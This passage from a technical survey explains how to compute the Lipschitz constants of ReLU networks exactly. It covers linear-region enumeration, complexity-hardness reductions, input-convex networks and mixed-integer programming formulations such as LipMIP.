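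The walk can start at any input inside a piece. Evaluating the network there gives the activation pattern, which gives one inequality per unit. Many of these inequalities are redundant, meaning that the others imply them. To test an inequality a·x ≤ b, Vincent and Schwager maximise a·x subject to the others. The inequality is redundant if the maximum is at most b. A faster test with a bounding box can remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities beforehand. Each inequality that remains defines a side that the piece shares with a neighbour.

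For the example network f, suppose the walk starts at (3, 0), where the pattern is 111. The inequalities are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≥ −1. The first two imply x₁ ≥ 0, so the third is redundant. So the piece has only two sides, and crossing them leads to the patterns 011 and 101. The walk continues this way until it has reached all seven pieces. It never reaches the impossible pattern 110, because no piece has a side that leads there.

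Crossing a side usually switches one unit, but it can switch several if their boundaries coincide. In the double tent map, crossing x = 0 from left to right turns on the first unit in each layer. Vincent and Schwager prove that only units whose boundary contains the shared side can change, and they give a rule for setting those units in the new piece.

The program only needs to store the on/off lists of the pieces it has visited, and it can stop at any time. Stopping early helps when one bad input is enough to answer the question. The walk found a violation in 0.01 seconds on two ACAS Xu networks that violated a safety property, while the full search took 20 and 32 seconds on two that satisfied it. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant always requires the full walk, because the steepest slope found is only a lower bound until every piece has been visited.

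Vincent and Schwager's largest run was on a two-input model of a taxiing aircraft steered by a neural network. The model had 93,298 pieces, and the run took 44 hours on a desktop computer.

Yarbrough and colleagues combine walking with the layer-by-layer approach. They walk among the pieces made by the first layer, start a new walk inside each of them for the second layer, and so on. Every piece lies inside exactly one piece of the previous layer, so two walks can never reach the same piece, and many processors can work at once without sharing a list of visited pieces. Yarbrough and colleagues compared their tool, Hyperlyve, with RPM and with Relucent, another tool from 2026, on a 64-core machine. Each run covered a bounded input region and had a one-hour limit.

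| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Pieces | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 78 s |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97 s | 72 s | 5 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8 s |
| LunarLander (control policy) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4 s | 37 s | 5 s |
| Rejoin (control policy) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940 s |

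In the last run, Hyperlyve processed about 6,800 pieces per second.

An enumeration that misses a piece can give the wrong Lipschitz constant, because the missing piece may be the steepest. Yarbrough and colleagues report that RPM gives incorrect results when many boundaries meet at one point, which happened on two other networks in their comparison. Rounding can also make an enumeration miss a piece. Hyperlyve treats a fragment as empty if the largest ball inside it has a radius below a small tolerance. In the five-layer zigzag with 1,024 pieces, the steepest piece is 1/100,000 long, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ would discard it.

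### Building the pieces from corners and edges

*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) starts from the corners of the pieces. With d inputs, a corner is typically a point where the values entering d units are all zero, so solving d linear equations locates it. Evaluating the network there shows whether each of the other units is on or off. Setting those d units to on or off in every combination then gives the patterns of the 2^d pieces that meet at the corner.

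The network f has three corners. At (0, 0) the first two units receive zero and the third is on, so the surrounding patterns are 111, 101, 011 and 001. The corner (−1, 1) adds 100 and 000, and the corner (−1, −1) adds 010, for a total of seven.

Small rounding errors do little harm here because the program already has a record of which units receive exactly zero at a corner, and a small error doesn't change the sign of the others. For random weights, the running time is polynomial in the number of units but exponential in the number of inputs. Masden tested the method on random networks with two to four inputs. Those with four inputs and two hidden layers had at most eight units per layer.

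Subdividing edges rather than whole pieces avoids much repeated work. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, points out that in a network with d inputs, 2^(d−1) pieces typically share each edge. When a new boundary crosses an edge, a method that cuts the pieces separately computes the same crossing point once for each of these pieces, or 128 times for eight inputs.

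Berzins's algorithm stores only corners and edges, starting with those of a box. For each unit in turn, it evaluates the incoming value at every corner. If the values at the two ends of an edge have opposite signs, the unit's boundary crosses the edge, and linear interpolation gives the position of the new corner. The algorithm splits the edge there and adds an edge between new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

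A graphics processor can do these steps for many edges at once, and in tests one processed millions of corners and edges in seconds. The test networks had four layers of 10, 20 or 40 units and up to ten inputs. Memory was the main limit, and Berzins considers the method impractical above eight inputs even for small networks. Computing the Lipschitz constant also requires the pieces themselves, and recovering them from the edges takes significantly more time and memory, with around 10⁸ entries to store in the largest tests.

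### Listing only some of the pieces

An image network has too many pieces to list, but a plane through its input space meets far fewer of them. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method for computing the pieces that meet a chosen two-dimensional region. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) includes a SplineCam picture of a five-layer convolutional network with an average width of 160 and 4,096 inputs, sliced along the plane through three training images. Even this slice contains a very large number of pieces. Berzins's edge method was on average about 20 times faster than SplineCam on two-dimensional problems that both can handle.

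Another option is to count only the pieces that a line crosses. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) does this exactly for networks with 160 to 384 units, using 100 lines for each trained network.

The steepest slope on a slice is only a lower bound for the Lipschitz constant. In f, the line x₂ = 0 passes through the pieces with patterns 000, 001 and 111, whose gradients have length at most 1, while the constant is √2. Humayun and colleagues found that statistics of the pieces vary little between randomly oriented slices, so a single slice may describe typical pieces well. But the Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest piece, which may be far from typical.

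Another option is to split the input region only where a particular question requires it. *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with the whole region and bounds the input to each unit. If the bounds show that a unit is always on or always off in the region, the program doesn't need to split the region for that unit. Otherwise, it can split the region along the unit's boundary and continue with the two parts. B splits produce at most B + 1 parts.

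The slope is known exactly on any part that has become a single piece, and only an upper bound is known on the rest. At every stage, the largest exact slope is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the largest value over all parts, whether an exact slope or an upper bound, is an upper bound on it. The two bounds are equal once every part is a single piece.

How much this saves depends on what is being computed. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) concerns properties that matter only along one surface, so its algorithm moves only between pieces that meet that surface, and it finds all of them if the surface is connected. The Lipschitz constant depends on every piece in the region, so splitting on demand helps only if an upper bound rules out a whole group of pieces at once, which is the idea behind branch and bound.

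Duan and colleagues tested their method on small problems. For a network trained on MNIST, they computed the slope of the piece containing each correctly classified test image, and most were between 2 and 7. A simple one-step attack succeeded on all 50 images with the steepest slopes but on only 14% of the 50 with the gentlest.

### How far enumeration can go

Any of these methods can be limited to a bounded region. ComputeRegions, for example, can start with the inequalities of a box instead of an empty list.

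Listing only the pieces in one region of the input space can greatly shorten the list. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a random network with N units and d inputs has about N^d/d! pieces over the whole input space. For a random network as large as LunarLander, with 128 units and eight inputs, that gives about 1.8 × 10¹² pieces. The region in Yarbrough and colleagues' test contained 734.

A bounded region helps much less when there are many inputs and most units can still switch inside it. Berzins notes that it took tens of hours on a server to count the pieces of one of Serra and colleagues' MNIST networks, which has 22 units and 784 inputs. TaxiNet, with 1,064 units but two inputs, had only 280,217 pieces.

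A region with 24 undecided units can contain up to 2²⁴ pieces, which would take about 41 minutes to list at 6,800 pieces per second. Listing can take up to 44 hours with 30 undecided units and up to five years with 40. That speed was for eight inputs. Hyperlyve finds the sides of a piece with a geometric routine that becomes much slower as inputs are added, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to work better in higher dimensions.

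Plain enumeration is the right method for networks with up to about eight inputs and a few hundred units, or about a thousand units with only two inputs, as long as the region contains no more than tens of millions of pieces. With more inputs, it remains feasible if no more than about 25 units are undecided. Within these limits, it gives the exact constant and a piece on which the network attains it. The same list of Jacobians can be used for any choice of norms.

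## Proofs that the exact constant is hard to compute

A large number of pieces makes enumeration slow, but a faster method might still find the steepest piece without checking the others. In the ten-layer tent map, for example, all 1,024 pieces are equally steep, so any one of them gives the Lipschitz constant.

Ruling out every such method requires a reduction, which turns each instance of a well-known hard problem into a network whose Lipschitz constant gives the answer. A fast algorithm for the constant would then solve the hard problem quickly too.

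### One hidden layer is enough

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact constant for the 2-norm is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore compute the exact constant for all such networks unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

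The proof needs only a network with n inputs, n units, no biases and output weights of 1:

f(x) = ReLU(m₁ · x) + ⋯ + ReLU(m_n · x),

where the weight vectors m₁, …, m_n are the rows of an invertible matrix M. It has four steps:

1. Every activation pattern is reachable. Given any on/off list, pick a positive number for each unit that should be on and a negative number for each unit that should be off. Because M is invertible, some input x gives the units exactly these incoming values.
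2. On the piece with pattern s, a list of zeros and ones, the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, which is Mᵀs. Its squared length is sᵀMMᵀs.
3. The squared Lipschitz constant is therefore the maximum of sᵀMMᵀs over all 2ⁿ corners of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. This function of s is convex, so its maximum over the whole cube also occurs at a corner.
4. Maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube is NP-hard.

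The hard part is choosing which units to turn on, because the weight vectors partly reinforce and partly cancel one another. The maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, shows how difficult this choice can be. The goal in that problem is to split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

To turn a connected graph into a network, use one input for each edge and one unit for each vertex. Each edge's input has weight 1 in the unit at one end of the edge and −1 in the unit at the other end. If both units are on, the two weights cancel in the gradient, and if both are off, neither appears. If exactly one is on, the gradient has an entry of 1 or −1 for that edge. The squared length of the gradient is then the number of edges between the "on" vertices and the "off" vertices, and the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the maximum cut. For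 a triangle, no split separates more than two of the three edges, so the constant is √2. (The matrix M isn't invertible here, because the incoming values always add up to zero. But this only makes two patterns unreachable, all on and all off, and both would have gradient zero.)

Restricting the input to a ball around the origin doesn't make the exact constant any easier to compute for these networks. They have no biases, so each linear region is a cone with its tip at the origin, and even a tiny ball intersects all of them.

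### The longest vector in a zonotope

The same problem has a geometric form. If each unit's slope λ_k can take any value between 0 and 1, the vectors λ₁m₁ + ⋯ + λ_n m_n fill a convex shape called a zonotope. In two dimensions, it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. The Lipschitz constant is the greatest distance from the origin to a point of the zonotope.

Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the network

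ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

Its zonotope is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1), which are the gradients on the network's six pieces. The longest gradient is (2, 2), so the constant is √8, about 2.83. Two of the eight activation patterns are unreachable, and both would give the gradient (1, 1), the centre of the hexagon.

Unreachable patterns can't cause an overestimate in a network with one hidden layer and positive output weights, because the longest vector in a zonotope always ends at a corner, and every corner is the gradient of an actual piece. The seven-piece example network has a negative output weight, so its unreachable pattern 110 could cause an overestimate.

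A zonotope made from n vectors in d dimensions has at most about n^(d−1) corners, so listing them all takes polynomial time when d, the number of inputs, is fixed. The NP-hardness proof relies on the number of inputs growing with the number of units.

### Rough estimates are hard too

Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms that always come close to the right answer. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the Lipschitz constant has no such algorithm when the input norm is the 1-norm or the ∞-norm. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c) of the true constant for any c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description. Any guaranteed factor would therefore have to grow almost as fast as the network.

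Their reduction starts from the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. This problem is among the hardest to approximate. The network has one input for each vertex and two hidden layers:

- The first hidden layer clamps each input to the range from −1 to 1, using two units per input: ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.
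- The second hidden layer has one unit for each vertex. For a vertex with r neighbours, the unit receives the vertex's own clamped input, minus those of its neighbours, minus r + 1 − ε, where ε is small. It is on only if its own input is close to 1 and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1.
- The output layer divides each unit's value by r + 1 and adds up the results.

Two neighbouring vertices can't both have their units on, because each unit would need its own input near 1 and the other's near −1. The units that are on therefore form an independent set. Each of them contributes at most r + 1 gradient entries of size 1/(r + 1), which add up to 1 in absolute value. Contributions to the same input never have opposite signs, so they don't cancel. This means the largest sum of absolute gradient entries, which is the Lipschitz constant for the ∞-norm, equals the size of the largest independent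 set.

In a graph of three vertices in a row, a–b–c, the largest independent set is {a, c}. When the units for a and c are both on, the gradient is (1/2, −1, 1/2), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 2. When only b's unit is on, they add up to 1. For the 1-norm, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds every unit in the second layer, so that the partial derivative with respect to that input alone counts the units that are on.

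The same construction shows that upper bounds on the constant can be harder to prove than lower bounds. An input where the slope is 5 proves that the constant is at least 5. A security guarantee requires proof that the constant is at most some value, and Jordan and Dimakis note that this problem is coNP-complete. Unless NP = coNP, some true upper bounds have no short proof.

Froese and colleagues extend the result to every p-norm and every approximation factor. They start from networks for which it is hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and pass the output through one more ReLU. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. Even an algorithm accurate only to within a factor of a million must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would solve the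 hard problem. The proof needs two hidden layers, because with one hidden layer a polynomial-time algorithm can check whether the function is zero everywhere.

### Few inputs

These reductions use networks with at least as many inputs as the graph has vertices or edges. Many control networks have only a few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units, enumerating the linear regions takes about n^d steps.

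A much better running time would be g(d) · poly(N), where N is the size of the input to the algorithm and g is any function of d alone. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable. For a network with n = 1,000 units and d = 10 inputs, n^d is 10³⁰, while a running time of this form, such as 2^d · n², is about 10⁹. Some questions about networks do have such algorithms. For example, deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output takes (d + 1)^d · poly(N) time.

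It was an open problem in 2025 whether such an algorithm exists for the Lipschitz constant. Froese and colleagues proved that computing the constant is W[1]-hard in d, which is strong evidence that none exists. W[1]-hard problems are at least as hard, in this sense, as finding a clique of k vertices, all joined to one another, in a graph with n vertices. Trying every set of k vertices takes about n^k steps, and nobody has found an algorithm that removes k from the exponent.

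The reduction uses a version of the clique problem in which every vertex has one of k colours, and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. The network has one input for each colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex.

- **Numbering the vertices.** Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 have this property.
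- **Vertex spikes.** For each colour, a function of that colour's input rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 around the number of every vertex of that colour. Each spike takes three ReLU units and has slopes of 8 and −8.
- **Edge ridges.** For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of the two inputs does the same around the sum for every edge between those colours, with slopes of 4 and −4.

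The sums must differ because a ridge depends only on the sum of two inputs. If the red vertices were numbered 1 and 2 and the blue ones 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would produce a ridge at 5, so 2 and 3 would also appear to be joined.

There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 of these functions, one for each colour and one for each pair of colours. They all reach 1 exactly when the inputs select a clique. If the graph has no such clique, every input makes at least one of them 0.

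So far, the clique affects the network's largest value, but the Lipschitz constant depends on its largest slope. To convert value into slope, Froese and colleagues add an input y that shifts every colour input by T · y. A vertex spike then has slope 8T in the direction of y. An edge ridge has slope 4 with respect to the sum of its two inputs, and that sum changes by 2T per unit of y, so its slope in the direction of y is also 8T.

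Just below a clique's position, all T functions rise with slope 8T in the direction of y, so their sum has slope 8T². Without a clique, at most T − 1 of the functions have a nonzero gradient at any point. The absolute values of each function's gradient entries add up to at most 8(T + 1), so the Lipschitz constant is at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8. The graph therefore has a clique exactly when the constant is at least 8T², and this holds for every p-norm.

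The smallest case has two colours, with one vertex of each, so T = 3. If the vertices are joined, the gradient where everything rises is (12, 12, 72), and the 2-norm Lipschitz constant is about 74, which is above 8T² = 72. If they are not joined, the steepest gradient is (8, 8, 48), and the constant is about 49, which is below 8T² − 8 = 64.

For larger cliques, the relative difference between the two cases is very small. With k = 10, T is 55 and the thresholds are 24,200 and 24,192, a difference of 0.03%. So the reduction shows that very precise estimates are hard to compute for one hidden layer, but it doesn't rule out that rough ones are easy.

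The network has only k + 1 inputs, so an algorithm that is fast for networks with few inputs would also find small cliques quickly. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, finding a clique of size k takes n^(Ω(k)) time, meaning that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k. No algorithm can then compute the Lipschitz constant in g(d) · N^(o(d)) time, so the exponent in the running time of enumeration is optimal up to a constant factor. That factor could still matter a great deal, since an algorithm that took n^(d/2) steps would reduce 10³⁰ steps to 10¹⁵. Whether such an algorithm exists is an open question.

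### How depth adds to the difficulty

W[1] is the first in a series of classes, followed by W[2], W[3] and so on. Each class contains the one before it, and complexity theorists believe that each is strictly larger than the last. A typical hard problem for W[t] is to decide whether a logical formula with t alternating levels of "and" and "or" has a solution with exactly k true variables.

Froese and colleagues proved that computing the exact constant is W[h]-hard in d for networks with h hidden layers. The k inputs specify which variables are true, and successive layers evaluate the levels of the formula. Suppose that a layer receives m values between 0 and 1 with sum S. Two ReLU units are enough for either operation:

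- "or": ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 1), which is positive if any of the values is positive.
- "and": ReLU(S − m + 1) − ReLU(S − m), which is positive only if all of them are.

The proof that the constant is hard to approximate needs a network with one more layer, because it adds a ReLU at the end of the network. For networks with h ≥ 2 hidden layers, approximating the constant within any factor is W[h − 1]-hard.

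If the depth is unlimited, the problem is hard even for networks with a single input. Froese and colleagues encode all k choices as the digits of one number. For example, if each choice has ten options, numbered 0 to 9, the choices 4, 7 and 2 give the input 472. The first hidden layer computes nine steep steps, just below 100, 200 and so on up to 900. The input has passed four of them, so the steps add up to 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, from which the next layer extracts the 7 in the same way. After k layers, the network has separated all the choices, and the remaining layers evaluate the formula as before.

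Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard, even for a function of one variable. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, the exponent of the running time must grow in proportion to the number of layers.

Packing also shows that the product of depth and input dimension in the exponent of the enumeration time, n^(hd), cannot be replaced with the sum h + d if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Froese and colleagues spread k choices over about √k inputs, with √k digits in each, so the depth and the number of inputs are both about √k, and their sum is also of order √k. An algorithm with only the sum in its exponent would therefore solve the formula problem in far less time than is possible under the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues prove this for deciding whether the network's output is ever positive, and adding one ReLU layer extends the result to the Lipschitz constant.

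### Input-convex networks

The known exceptions come from input-convex networks, whose weights are all nonnegative after the first layer, so they always compute convex functions. Engineers use them in optimal control and optimal transport, partly because a polynomial-time algorithm can find the input that minimises the output.

Along any straight line, the slope of a convex function never decreases. The steepest slope in a direction u therefore occurs far out along that direction, where the biases no longer matter. If f₀ is the same network with its biases removed, this slope is simply f₀(u), and the Lipschitz constant is the largest value of f₀ on the unit ball of the input norm. Since f₀ is convex, its maximum over a shape with flat sides occurs at a corner:

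- The unit ball of the 1-norm has 2d corners, one in each direction along each axis. Checking them takes polynomial time.
- The unit ball of the ∞-norm is a cube with 2^d corners, so checking them takes 2^d · poly(N) time.
- The unit ball of the 2-norm is round, and every point on its surface is a candidate.

Froese and colleagues proved the first two running times, for input-convex networks of any depth, by solving a linear program for each corner. In the hexagon example, the constant is f₀(1, 0) = 2 for the 1-norm and f₀(1, 1) = 4 for the ∞-norm.

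Two papers from August 2026 show that the round case (p-norms with p strictly between 1 and ∞) is hard even with one hidden layer. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that computing the constant for the 2-norm is NP-complete and W[1]-hard in d. This holds even for networks with no biases, output weights of 1 and at most nine nonzero weights per unit, all integers. Das and colleagues proved W[1]-hardness for every rational p in this range. They also showed that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm runs in g(d) · N^(o(d)) time, so enumeration is essentially optimal here too.

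Both proofs rely on the ball being round. Any number of points fit on a circle, all equally far from its centre. The polygon with these points and their opposites as corners is a zonotope, and its longest vectors are exactly the ones that end at its corners. Das and colleagues assign such a polygon to each colour in the clique problem, with a pair of opposite corners for each vertex of that colour. Each of the longest vectors in the combined zonotope then corresponds to a choice of one vertex of each colour. A second, much smaller part of the construction adds a little length for each pair of chosen vertices joined by an edge, so the length of the longest vector determines whether there is a clique. The network needs 2k inputs and no negative output weights.

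To pass from the 2-norm to other norms, Das and colleagues use the approximation

(1 + εx)^p + (1 − εx)^p ≈ 2 + p(p − 1)ε²x²,

which holds for small ε. If each coordinate x becomes the pair 1 + εx and 1 − εx, the p-norm of the new vector increases with the 2-norm of the old one. An algorithm for the p-norm would therefore also solve the 2-norm problem.

Das and colleagues mention two more independent proofs from around the same time. Cao, Qi and Wang covered the same range of norms, and a pipeline of AI agents proved the 2-norm case.

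The exact results for networks with one hidden layer depend on the norm as follows:

| Input norm | Weights of any sign | Input-convex |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in d | polynomial time |
| ∞-norm | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in d | 2^d · poly(N) time, but NP-hard when d can grow |
| 2-norm | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in d | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in d |

Lipschitz constants are easier to estimate for input-convex networks. Since f₀ has the same Lipschitz constant L as f, moving a distance ε from the best direction lowers the value of f₀ by at most εL. So it is enough to try a set of directions such that every direction is within ε of one in the set, and (1 + 2/ε)^d directions suffice. Shenmaier's 2018 randomized algorithm for one hidden layer has a running time of this form. It finds a value within a fraction ε of the maximum with probability at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

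With five inputs and a tolerance of 10%, (1 + 2/ε)^d is about four million. Tightening the tolerance to 1% raises it to 3 × 10¹¹, and using ten inputs at 10% raises it to 1.7 × 10¹³.

Froese and colleagues give another randomised method, which first replaces the n weight vectors with about d log d/ε² others that generate nearly the same zonotope. It then lists the corners of the new zonotope, in time that depends on d and ε but hardly on n. Cao and colleagues give a deterministic method that takes g(d) · ε^(−(d−1)/2) time, up to polynomial factors.

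In all three methods, the number of inputs appears in the exponent of 1/ε. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana proved that, for the 2-norm, no deterministic algorithm can avoid this by reaching every accuracy ε in g(d) · poly(N, 1/ε) time, unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable.

### Trained networks

All these theorems are worst-case results. They show that no algorithm is both fast and exact on every network of a given kind, but the constant of a particular trained network may still be easy to compute. The networks in the reductions have hand-placed spikes for every vertex of a graph, and nothing shows that training produces similar networks.

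Some of these constructions look especially unlikely to arise from training. In the one-input construction, the steps must separate whole numbers up to n^k. If the input is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the network needs slopes of about 2n^k and breakpoints placed with matching precision. Hanin and Rolnick's sawtooth example showed that random noise easily destroys structures that need such precision.

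The reductions for one hidden layer are harder to dismiss. Froese and colleagues point out that each hidden unit in these reductions has only a few nonzero weights, none of them very large, so assuming small and sparse weights doesn't remove the difficulty. An assumption that removed it would have to keep the number of pieces small and make them easy to list. Froese and colleagues say it is unclear which assumptions of this kind would be natural, or whether trained networks satisfy them.

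The theorems also describe how running time grows with network size, so they don't set a minimum running time for a network of a given size. Enumeration still works in a region with only 20 undecided units. Jordan and Dimakis observe that solvers for mixed-integer programs, which also take exponential time in the worst case, usually finish much sooner. They rely on this to compute exact constants for small trained networks, but expect that their method won't scale to the largest image classifiers.

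## Exact computation by mixed-integer programming

Jordan and Dimakis followed their hardness proof with LipMIP, a method that computes the exact constant for small networks. It turns the search for the steepest piece into a mixed-integer program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, where some variables must be 0 or 1. In LipMIP, most of these 0/1 variables represent whether a unit is on or off.

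### Forward and backward passes in one program

The program encodes both the forward pass and the backward pass. The forward pass computes every unit's incoming value from the input, which determines which on/off patterns are reachable. The backward pass computes the gradient by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. Both passes use the same on/off variables, so the solver can only choose a gradient whose pattern some input produces.

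The double tent map T(T(x)) on [0, 1] shows why the forward pass matters. Let a₁ and a₂ be the states of the first layer's units, and a₃ and a₄ those of the second layer's. The backward pass gives the slope

(2a₁ − 4a₂)(2a₃ − 4a₄).

Without the forward-pass constraints, the maximum slope would be 16, with a₂ and a₄ equal to 1 and the other two states equal to 0. But a₂ = 1 requires x ≥ 1/2 and a₁ = 0 requires x ≤ 0, so no input produces this combination. The constraints exclude it, which reduces the maximum slope to 4.

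For a unit whose incoming value z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the program has a binary variable a and two inequalities:

z ≤ ua and z ≥ l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first becomes z ≤ 0 and the second becomes z ≥ l, which is always true. If a = 1, the second becomes z ≥ 0 and the first is always true.

The unit's output is the product za. A linear program can't multiply two variables, so LipMIP replaces each product y = xa, where x lies between l and u, with four more inequalities:

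la ≤ y ≤ ua and x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first pair forces y to be 0. If a = 1, the second pair forces y to equal x.

For a network with one output, the backward pass then works as follows:

1. Start with the output weights, which are the partial derivatives of the output with respect to the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Multiply each unit's derivative by its a. The result is the derivative with respect to the unit's incoming value.
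3. Multiply the resulting vector by the transpose of the layer's weight matrix, which gives the derivatives with respect to the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer. After the first hidden layer, the result is the gradient.

Step 3 is already linear, and step 2 uses the product inequalities.

### Why every unit needs bounds

Each of these inequalities contains a bound, l or u. A bound that is too narrow would exclude real inputs, and without a finite bound, an inequality couldn't be switched off when it shouldn't apply. LipMIP therefore needs a bounded input region.

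The method finds the bounds by passing intervals through the network. If a layer's input x lies within r of a centre c, coordinate by coordinate, then Wx + b lies within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the resulting interval for a unit excludes zero, the unit's state is known and the variable a becomes a constant. The same kind of calculation bounds the derivatives in the backward pass.

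Loose bounds l and u don't change the exact answer, but they make the program harder to solve because they weaken its linear relaxation, in which each a may take any value from 0 to 1. The relaxation allows more solutions than the original program, so its maximum is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Jordan and Dimakis call this bound LipLP, and it takes polynomial time to compute.

Take the example network f on the box where x₁ and x₂ lie between −3 and 3, with the 1-norm on inputs. The constant is the largest absolute entry of the gradient

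(a₁ + a₂ − a₃, a₁ − a₂).

The incoming values of the first two units lie between −6 and 6, and that of the third lies between −2 and 4. Setting a₁ = a₂ = 1 in the relaxation makes the first entry large. This requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, so x₁ ≥ 0. The third unit then receives at least 1, so the constraint z ≤ ua gives 1 ≤ 4a₃, and a₃ is at least 1/4. With these values, the first entry is at most 1 + 1 − 1/4 = 1.75, and lowering a₁ or a₂ doesn't increase this maximum.

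The exact constant is 1, and free patterns give 2. The relaxation closes a quarter of the gap between them. With a smaller box it does better, and with a larger one it does worse:

| Range of x₁ and x₂ | Third unit's incoming value | Linear relaxation | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 to 3 | −2 to 4 | 1.75 | 1 |
| −300 to 300 | −299 to 301 | 1.997 | 1 |

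In the smallest box, the third unit is always on, so a₃ = 1 and the relaxation is already exact. In the largest box, the relaxation only requires a₃ to be at least 1/301, so it hardly constrains the unit.

The appendix to the LipMIP paper gives a different pair of inequalities for the on/off variable. For the third unit on the middle box, that pair would exclude every input with x₁ > 1, while the pair given above excludes no inputs.

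### How the solver skips patterns

A mixed-integer solver first solves the relaxation. If some a comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into two, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and solves the relaxation of each.

For f on the middle box, only the first entry of the gradient could exceed 1, and the relaxation gives 1.75 with a₃ = 1/4. The solver splits on a₃:

- With a₃ = 1, the maximum is 1. The pattern 111 attains it and is reachable, so the constant is at least 1. This single linear program settles four of the eight patterns.
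- With a₃ = 0, the maximum is 5/3. This is more than 1, so the solver splits again, on a₁. With a₁ = 0 the maximum is 1, which settles two more patterns. With a₁ = 1 it is still 5/3, so the solver splits on a₂. The choice a₂ = 1 is the impossible pattern 110, and a₂ = 0 gives 1.

No subproblem can now exceed 1, so the constant is 1. The solver needed seven linear programs for eight patterns, so it saved little. In a larger network, though, discarding one subproblem with 40 undecided units can remove up to 2⁴⁰ patterns. The saving depends on how soon the upper bounds fall below the steepest slope found so far.

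### Which norms fit

The program's objective must be linear, which suits two of the three common input norms, the ∞-norm and the 1-norm. For the ∞-norm, the program adds up the absolute values of the gradient entries, using |g| = ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g). Each absolute value needs one more binary variable, unless the bounds already fix the sign of g. An image network with 784 inputs can therefore need 784 binary variables for the norm alone. For the 1-norm, the program needs the largest absolute entry instead, which it can also compute with ReLUs, since max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p).

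The Euclidean length of the gradient is the square root of a sum of squares, which no finite set of linear inequalities describes exactly. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, handle this by allowing quadratic expressions. Their program chooses an input, a pattern and also a direction v of length at most 1. It multiplies v by the Jacobian one layer at a time and maximises the squared length of the result. They give no running times, so it is unclear how large a network the method can solve.

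LipMIP also covers networks with several outputs, for output norms that linear inequalities can describe. Jordan and Dimakis designed one such norm for classifiers, so that a single constant bounds the differences between scores. They tested it on networks with eight inputs, three hidden layers of 40 units and 100 classes. Treating the score differences separately took 98 seconds on average and gave 72. The combined norm took 6 seconds but gave 350, which would shrink a certified radius by a factor of almost five.

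### The trap at kinks

Where a unit receives exactly zero, both a = 0 and a = 1 satisfy the inequalities. This freedom can produce a slope that the network doesn't have. Jordan and Dimakis illustrate the problem with a complicated way to write the identity function:

x = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The slope is 1 everywhere. The chain rule gives 2 − a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are each 1 if the corresponding unit is on and 0 if it is off. For any x other than 0, exactly one unit is on and the result is 1. But at x = 0, the software library PyTorch takes the derivative of ReLU to be 0 for both units and returns a slope of 2. A mixed-integer program would find the same false maximum.

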